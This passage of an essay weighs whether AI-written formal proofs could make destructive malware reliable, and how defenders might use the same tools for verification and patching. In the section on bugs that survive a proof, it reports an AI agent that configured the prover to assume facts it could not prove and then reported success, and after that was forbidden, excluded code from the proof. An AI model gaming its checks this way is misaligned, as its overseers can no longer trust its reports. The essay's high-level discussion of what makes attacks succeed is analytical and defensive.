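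In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and runs the results. If two compiled versions of a program give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. The ordinary compilers had bugs in the stages that rearrange code to make it faster. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that the researchers found no bugs in those stages of CompCert, which had been proved correct, but did find some in its front end, which had not. This is strong evidence that a proof prevents bugs only in the code it covers.

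Few developers have followed these examples, partly because the cost seems to rise faster than the size of the program. In seL4's components, the specification grew in proportion to the code, and other data suggest that a proof grows with the square of its specification. If a program of *L* lines takes *P* person-years to prove, a program of *n* lines would then take:

*P* × (*n*/*L*)²

Proving the 10,000 lines of seL4 correct took 20 person-years. If effort grows with the square of the number of lines, the same work would take 320 million person-years for the 40 million lines of Linux and about 1,550 for VoidLink, the AI-written malware of 88,000 lines. These estimates are rough at best because they are based on seL4 alone.

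### Small programs in 2025 and 2026

"Vericoding" means having an AI system write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested nine AI models on this task in Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write much more of it.

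| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of the nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. In those cases the model had proved something other than what was intended.

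These results went out of date within months. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) ran GPT-5.4 as an agent that could search Lean's mathematical library and use up to 50 model calls per task. It solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues had used more tasks and usually allowed five attempts, so the results are not directly comparable. Yao also found that closed models from American companies had hardly improved when working without extended reasoning. Much of the gain probably came from letting the model see its errors and try again.

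A newer system, described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), has solved nearly all of several other benchmarks. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without any extra training and splits a proof among many agents, more than 300 for the hardest ones. On a set of 189 small programs, the best model in the set's original 2025 test proved only 4.9% of the statements. The company Harmonic proved or disproved 96.8% later that year, and the newer system proved or disproved all of them. It also proved or disproved 597 of 600 statements from industrial verification projects, of which specialised provers in an earlier study had managed at most 3%.

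Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. They had an AI system solve programming puzzles in Rust, translated the programs into Lean and had another agent write statements about them. Numbers in these programs have a maximum value, and adding 1 to it fails. A proof has to show that this never happens, even if the mathematical answer is obvious. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of half an hour for each. It proved 67% of the statements for easy puzzles and 38% for hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI system wrote them.

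The same system proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a post by Galois, a company that sells formal verification, takes AI's success with mathematical proofs as a sign that software verification can now scale. That success is good evidence of skill at proving, but the system solved over 99% of the competition problems and only half of the statements about short Rust programs, which shows that the two tasks differ. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) also argues that strong results in formal mathematics need not carry over to verified code.

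### Whole programs

Large programs are harder to prove correct because their parts depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write 43 programs, each with several modules and based on real software, and prove them correct. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, finished 27 of them within 90 minutes. Ten programs were too hard for any of the agents, even when they were given finished code and only had to prove it correct.

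The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications. It fully proved 63% of the programs because its failures were concentrated in the rest. If failures had been independent, a program with the average number of specifications, 63, would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being fully proved. Specifications in the unfinished programs often depended on the same few facts, which the agent never discovered. Agents that finished a program usually built a library of intermediate results and used each one in several proofs.

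In five cases, an agent made the proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one that met the same specifications. Many attackers would accept a slower program to get a proof.

Ninety minutes is also very little time for such work. Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), spent 102 days with AI agents on a much larger proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how they proved properties of xv6, a teaching operating system that was not designed for verification and whose kernel has 6,657 lines. The proof starts from a detailed description of the processor and covers several processor cores working at once, interruptions by devices and power failures at any moment. It is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for every line of the kernel, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

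If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on the proof every day, they spent a little over half a person-year, or about 1/27 of the human time per line that seL4 took. Part of the difference comes from methods that other researchers developed after seL4, and the two theorems also cover different things. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

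A German security company got similar savings from a less ambitious kind of proof. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. For one encryption scheme, six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp puts the saving at a factor of 20 to 40 but warns that this single comparison is only illustrative. AI agents wrote almost all of the collection's nearly 78,000 lines. A few parts are proven to compute the right result, but most of the rest is proven only not to crash from an overflow, a missing item or a similar fault.

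*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years. Both projects appear to have exceeded that already. With a speed-up of 27 times, the square formula gives 57 person-years for a program of VoidLink's length, which is within a government's budget but beyond a lone criminal's. The true figure may be much lower, because the formula comes from proofs that people wrote by hand. Proving that a program of this length never crashes already takes little work.

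AI systems can write such proofs with widely available tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general programming agents like Claude Code do better than software built specifically to guide AI systems through proofs.

### No checker for every program

In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to support the sceptics by establishing a permanent obstacle. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no program can decide in every case which programs have it.

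To prove this, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program will ever open the gardener's greenhouse windows. For any program *X*, we could write a new program that first runs *X* in isolation and then opens the windows. The windows open only if *X* eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether *X* finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this for every *X*.

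The theorem applies to AI systems as much as to any other software, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker may still handle many programs and give up on the rest. An author also needs a proof for only one program and can write that program to be easy to prove, as the agents in Ye and colleagues' test did.

Wolfram found that exactly 17 of his abstract machines with two internal states always add 1 correctly, and he found proofs that cover all of them. He expects some proofs to become arbitrarily long as the machines grow. He also argues that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything computationally significant. An operating-system kernel such as xv6 surely does something significant, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved only the properties of it that they had chosen. Rice's theorem therefore gives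 almost no support to the claim that bugs will always prevent a particular attack.

### Bugs that survive a proof

In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found serious bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. They came from developers' wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network, mistakes in the specifications, and faulty verification tools. None was in the proved logic that coordinated the computers.

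AI-written proofs have the same weaknesses. The programmer who had an agent attack Lean's version of zlib found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A small file could list a data size so large that, when the runtime calculated how much memory it needed, the result exceeded the largest number the computer can store. The result then wrapped round to a tiny number, and the runtime reserved far too little memory. The proof relied on the runtime being correct. Lean's developers fixed the error on 14 April 2026, according to the Lean (2026) release notes.

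Kaashoek and Zeldovich based their proof on the official model of a standard processor and found a bug in that model. Their main theorem specifies only which outputs are allowed, so an operating system that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ruled this out for xv6 by running it and typing a command.

In a program for secure connections, one of Philipp's agents combined the right inputs for each encryption key in the wrong order, a mistake much like the reversed addresses in the Ukrainian grid malware. Every proof succeeded and the connection seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program of the same kind. Nobody had specified the order, so no proof covered it. In another case, an agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. Standard tests of the larger versions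 exposed the error.

An agent can also avoid a difficult proof. One of Philipp's agents set the prover to assume the facts the agent could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded many whole pieces of code from the proof. Ganguly and colleagues prevent such tricks by fixing the statement to be proved before the proof attempt begins and rejecting any proof that adds assumptions. This works if somebody other than the agent has written the right statement.

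Writing the right specification seems to be the harder job for AI systems. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) created formal specifications for the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. It solved 85.0% of the problems without a specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it wrote its own specifications, it did no better than without them, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

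The rise to 95.1% may overstate the value of a formal specification. OpenAI found that some of this benchmark's tests require details that the bug reports never mention. Ma and colleagues' specifications may have supplied some of those details, because the agent that wrote them had seen the tests and the official repair. The result for self-written specifications does not have this problem, and it is directly relevant to an AI system that attacks on its own, which has nobody to give it a correct specification.

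### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more basic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, found simpler versions and used the result in their own work. A proof about a program is long and dull, so nobody will do any of this, and a mistake in it could survive indefinitely.

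They were right that nobody would read such proofs, including the 1.6 million lines about xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count this as an advantage of using a proof assistant, because the assistant, Rocq, checks every line and people need to read only the theorem.

Trust then depends on a much smaller program, the checker, which can attract the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted. A talk published by Lean lists four programs that check Lean proofs, three of them independent of the original. Extra checkers help, but someone determined to cheat may still find a different flaw in each. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the person who found the July 2026 bug in Lean's kernel then built a false proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in one of the other checkers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich translated their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a flaw in one proof assistant is unlikely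 to explain their result.

The 1979 objection still applies to specifications, which no machine can compare with what people want. An attacker working in secret cannot ask hundreds of other engineers to criticise a specification, as the writers of a public standard can. Several AI systems could look for mistakes in it, as the auditors in Ma and colleagues' project did, but this check is weaker than it sounds because models often make the same mistakes as one another.

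### What a memory-safe language leaves

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. That is probably too high for software in general, since figures of this size usually come from large products written in C and C++, which allow such errors.

Philipp's results show how much can still go wrong in a program without memory errors. His proofs of run-time safety are stricter than safe Rust's guarantees, because they establish in advance that a program will never stop because of an overflow or a missing item. They still did not catch the wrongly ordered key or the faulty encoding step. The port of Bun to Rust also introduced regressions unrelated to memory, such as a limit that was far too low.

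We can also ask which remedy would have helped the authors of the faulty attacks described earlier:

| Error | Would a memory-safe language have prevented it? | Would a proof have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm: far too many copies | No | Only with a correct model of how the network would respond |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016: reversed addresses | No | Yes, if the specification had the right order |
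| WannaCry: readable originals left behind | No | Yes, if the specification required their removal |
| KmsdBot: a crash over a missing space | No, its authors already used such a language | Yes |
| VECT: overwritten nonces | No | Yes |
| Sicarii: a discarded key, if that was an error | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5: the belief that the internet was simulated | No | No |

A memory-safe language would have prevented none of these seven errors, though it might have prevented the separate memory error that Halcyon reported in VECT. Machine-checked proof does much better. The specification for VECT would be that decrypting an encrypted file with the right key returns the original, which is almost the same as zlib's specification.

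But a simple test would also have exposed all five errors that a proof could have caught. These errors are famous, and simple errors may be more likely to become famous, so the sample probably makes testing look more effective than it is. Even so, these attackers' software did not fail for lack of proofs.

### Which parts of an attack can be specified

An attacker can specify some of the four jobs of destructive software (getting in, spreading or persisting, staying under direction and causing harm) better than others. Encrypting data, communicating with the attacker and reading commands follow rules that the attacker chooses or can look up. The behaviour of a common operating system is harder to describe, but anyone can study a copy. An attacker usually has to guess how a particular company has arranged its network, and can't specify in advance exactly what its staff will do during the attack.

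Industrial equipment is difficult for a different reason. The laws that govern a turbine are well known, but an attacker also needs to know the settings of its safety devices, the wear on its parts and any changes that engineers made without recording them. If a proof assumes the wrong details, it doesn't show that the software would work on the real turbine.

Attackers also need a proof that their program finishes its task, which security proofs often leave out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 never does certain wrong things, but not that it keeps making progress. A wiper that did nothing would satisfy many theorems of that sort. Whether a wiper finishes its task on other people's computers depends on those machines staying switched on and connected.

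A simple calculation shows what proof could add. Suppose an attack can fail in three independent ways: through a coding error, with probability *s*; through a wrong belief about the target, with probability *b*; or because defenders react in time, with probability *r*. Its chance of success is:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)

A perfect proof of the program reduces *s* to zero and leaves *b* and *r* unchanged. If *b* is 40% and *r* is 50%, the attack has at most a 30% chance of success, however good the code is. With *s* at 50%, a proof doubles the chance from 15% to 30%. If testing has already brought *s* down to 5%, a proof raises the chance only from 28.5% to 30%.

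For most attackers, the second case is probably closer to the truth. They can also test most of the parts of an attack that they can specify well, such as encryption, but they can neither specify nor test how defenders will respond. Proof adds most where the rules are clear but a realistic test is impossible. For example, when software coordinates thousands of copies across many computers, a rare sequence of messages could make the whole system fail. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that proof works well for this kind of coordination logic.

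Premise 4 is therefore already false for coding errors in small programs with clear specifications. It may well be false by 2030 for programs of tens of thousands of lines, because AI systems are improving so quickly. It remains true for mistaken assumptions about the target and its defenders, which no proof of the program can remove.

### Simulation and trial

An attacker can check some beliefs about the target by experiment. Ma and colleagues, working on ordinary software, relied on assumptions about existing code in their proofs, so they ran that code on many inputs and revised any assumption that failed. Attackers can do the same with any software they can obtain, which includes most operating systems and office programs. For an attack that erases ordinary computers, this could remove most of the remaining uncertainty about the machines themselves.

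Testing in a simulation works less well when the target is a particular network or plant. An intruder can observe the target and correct the simulation to match, and some intruders have gone unnoticed for months, which leaves plenty of time to do this. But observing a plant as it runs doesn't reveal how it will behave when pushed past its limits. An attacker can learn that only from an accurate replica, which few besides governments could build, or by experimenting on the real plant, which may trigger a shutdown, as it did in Saudi Arabia.

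People are the hardest part to simulate. An attacker could roughly estimate how quickly a security team disconnects its machines by having AI agents play the defenders or by practising on smaller companies. These tests would reveal little about an attack that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, because the total depends on how long thousands of organisations take to recover when they all need the same technicians and replacement parts at once. No cyberattack has come near that size, so the attacker would have no real case to check a simulation against. The attacker could release the software in stages and correct it after each one, but defenders would also learn from each stage what to fix.

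## Whether the same tools protect the targets

Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix bugs in their own software. Destructive software often uses such bugs to get in or spread, as WannaCry and the Morris worm did.

Two yearly studies suggest that about a third of intrusions begin with an exploited software vulnerability. The telecommunications company Verizon attributes 31% of the incidents it analysed to exploited vulnerabilities and 13% to stolen passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Of the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, 32% began with exploited vulnerabilities and 11% with phone calls that tricked staff, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Flawless software would have blocked only about a third of these intrusions at the first step,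 and some of those attackers would have found another way in.

Vulnerabilities probably matter more for catastrophic attacks than for attacks on a single company. An intruder can get into one company by tricking an employee over the phone, but software that takes over millions of computers needs a way in that works on most of them, such as a flaw they share or a supplier they all trust.

### Why defenders might gain more

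*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay that the security expert Bruce Schneier published on his blog in April 2026, makes an optimistic case for defenders. When they find a vulnerability, they can release a patch, a repair to software already in use, and "deny it to attackers forever". Attackers who find one can use it only until somebody fixes it.

Defenders also often have a program's source code, its human-readable version, which makes flaws easier to find. This gives them no advantage with open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and the advantage may not last for commercial ones. Schneier believes AI tools will soon be able to find flaws in commercial programs without the source code.

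Defenders have a more durable advantage in their knowledge of the target. A company can rehearse on an accurate copy of its own network, which an attacker can seldom do. It can also search for bugs with the models an attacker would use. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so a company that searches first will probably find much of what an attacker with the same model would find later. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois.

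Galois nevertheless expects defenders to lose a race to find bugs, because an attacker needs only one good bug and defenders need to find them all. Small error rates add up for defenders too. If a company has 100 possible ways in and each has a 99% chance of being closed, there is a 63% chance that at least one is open. If each has a 99.9% chance of being closed, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one is open.

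An attacker may need only one gap to get into a company, but software needs many to spread around the world. In the earlier example of software that spreads by itself, each copy tried three machines and succeeded half the time. If 40% of machines have a patch that keeps it out, the success rate falls to 30%, so each copy infects an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. Defenders can therefore stop such an attack without patching every machine, but they would need to patch more than 80% if each copy tried ten. That many machines may not be patched in time. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers about two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

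### What to prove correct first

A patch usually removes one bug, while a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs in the code it covers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with programs of under 200,000 lines that a great many people rely on, and suggests five candidates:

| Program | What it does | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual computers in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 |
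| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet, in billions of devices | 149,000 |
| KVM | Runs virtual computers on Linux, for several cloud companies | 150,000 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones, browsers and other software | 156,000 |

If AI saves as much labour as it seems to have saved on the xv6 proof, the essay's formula gives about 19 person-years to verify Firecracker and 180 to verify SQLite. Large companies could afford that. Verifying whole browsers and operating systems, with tens of millions of lines, is still far from feasible.

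Work has begun on verifying some widely used software. Claude's version of zlib has a proof of its most important property. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) mentions Signal Shot, a project to verify the Rust code of the messaging app Signal in Lean, and reports that Amazon applies automated reasoning to every deployment of its storage service S3.

A proof that a program is correct protects nobody until people use the program. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure connections, but few organisations adopted it, partly because developers would have to rewrite any application that uses its popular competitor, OpenSSL, to switch. AI could do much of that rewriting, but the question of who pays for the proof would remain, because every user of a free program benefits while its maintainers bear most of the cost.

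Code that has been proven correct can also implement a bad design decision. Runtime Verification, which sells such proofs, describes how KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million. KelpDAO relied on a single outside verifier, which signed a forged message after attackers compromised it. The code worked as written. Writing a specification might have drawn attention to this reliance, but someone would still have had to recognise it as a risk.

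### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven AI systems searched real open-source programs for 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each had up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to AI models, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program.

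Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. CyberScoop reported at the time of the final that the systems had found 77%, but DARPA later corrected the total of 70 planted flaws on which that figure was based.

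Only part of this success was due to AI. In a separate experiment under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. The contest systems were better at finding flaws that only a carefully constructed input could trigger, such as a PDF file with a particular structure.

The systems' own bugs determined much of the result, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. One of the programs the systems had to search needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Another system ran out of memory and stopped permanently after submitting more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw.

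Patches that passed every automatic check were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI tools and had experts inspect the patches that passed. The experts found that 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's were faulty. For the two highest-scoring systems in the contest, the share was 16% to 21%. Some patches prevented the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges. These tools used models from 2025, but Ma and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models still have the problem.

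Such errors hurt defenders more than attackers, whose code may only have to work once. A patch has to fix the vulnerability on every machine that receives it without breaking anything else. CrowdStrike's update showed how much damage a trusted supplier's mistake can do, so companies have good reason to test patches before installing them, even though testing gives attackers more time.

### The wait for installation

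Writing a patch now takes far less time than getting people to install it. CyberScoop reports Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, based on data from February 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* includes a US health research official's figure for health care.

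| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge systems submit a patch | 45 minutes on average |
| Organisations fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit (Verizon) | 43 days (median) |
| Organisations patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit (Moody's) | 87 days (median) |
| Health-care organisations patch their software | 491 days on average |

Verizon's median had risen from 32 days the year before, and the share of these flaws that organisations fully fixed had fallen from 38% to 26%. The security-testing company Synack instead found that average repair times fell by about 47% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Organisations that pay for security testing probably fix flaws faster than most.

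Attackers are much faster. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven.

When patching takes much longer than attacking, faster patching can reduce an organisation's exposure by more than faster attacks can increase it. If attackers need four days after a bug is disclosed to exploit it, and an organisation needs 43 days to patch it, the organisation is exposed for 39 days. If AI lets the attackers strike within an hour, the exposure grows only to about 43 days. If AI instead helps the organisation install a reliable patch within a week, the exposure shrinks to three days.

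AI may also help attackers exploit more flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, up from 11 a month in 2025. They suggest that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch. But attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security, so most newly found flaws do little immediate harm. Defenders who know which flaws attackers are using can fix those first.

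Installing patches quickly does not help when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists. In 2018, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch, but in 2025 they did so an estimated seven days before it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This change is probably real, because Google's monthly counts imply that about three quarters of the flaws exploited in 2025 had no patch when attackers first used them. The average alone is weaker evidence because a few extreme cases can distort it. If attackers exploited one flaw 160 days before its patch and nine others ten days after theirs, the average would also be seven days before.

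Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may no longer work well either. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that criminals have also used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, although Google may have stopped them before they could use it widely.

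### Old equipment, deceived staff and new code

Some targets will never receive a patch. Schneier points out that much old software has no security team and that some devices cannot accept updates. He expects household devices and the older software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants to be especially vulnerable. According to Galois, attackers used Claude and GPT models in 2026 to try to break into water infrastructure that serves more than five million people around Monterrey, Mexico.

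An owner can still protect such equipment by disconnecting it from the internet or placing a newer system in front of it to block suspicious traffic. Schneier imagines AI systems doing the blocking. But the devices that control access to a network are also targets, and many cannot run ordinary security software. Kutscher reports that intruders have stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep only 90 days of the records that might reveal them.

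Better code also doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". He adds that ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups, which makes recovery harder. Defenders can keep backups that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot alter. Such backups would limit the harm from a wiper regardless of how it got in or how well it was written.

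Meanwhile, AI is adding new code that needs protection. Google's researchers counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, though attackers are known to have exploited only a handful of such flaws. Schneier thinks programs that AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, but he notes that a program made for one person is harder to attack because outsiders usually have no copy to study. Flaws in such programs are also less useful for a catastrophic attack, since each one exposes very few targets.

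### Which side benefits first

Attackers will probably benefit first wherever owners patch slowly. When defenders find and publish a flaw, they protect everyone who installs the fix but also show attackers where to look on unpatched machines. A burst of discoveries by defenders could therefore make organisations that patch quickly safer while leaving those that patch slowly less safe for months.

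AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. In about a month, Anthropic's Mythos and around 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI estimates open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills. That lead is longer than Moody's median of 87 days for installing a patch, but much shorter than the 491 days in health care. An earlier estimate of the lead was six to ten months. The lead also doesn't protect against attackers who get access to a leading model, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

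Part of the head start also passes before anyone writes a patch. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that some bug-reporting programmes have closed because they could not keep up. One was run by cURL, the project that develops libcurl, one of the five candidates for early verification.

Defenders should benefit more as new software replaces old. Before releasing a new program, a developer can use the best available models to search it for bugs, and can write the most important parts in a form that is easy to prove correct. Schneier thinks such programs could eventually have no easily findable vulnerabilities. Proofs will probably take longer to help than automatic bug-finding, since other developers still have to build the first verified components into their products.

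The change would come sooner if AI could write patches reliable enough to install within days without lengthy tests. It would come later if open-weight models caught up with the leading ones while patching remained slow. Until then, hospitals and utilities with old equipment are likely to be among the most exposed targets, and a long failure there could injure thousands of people.
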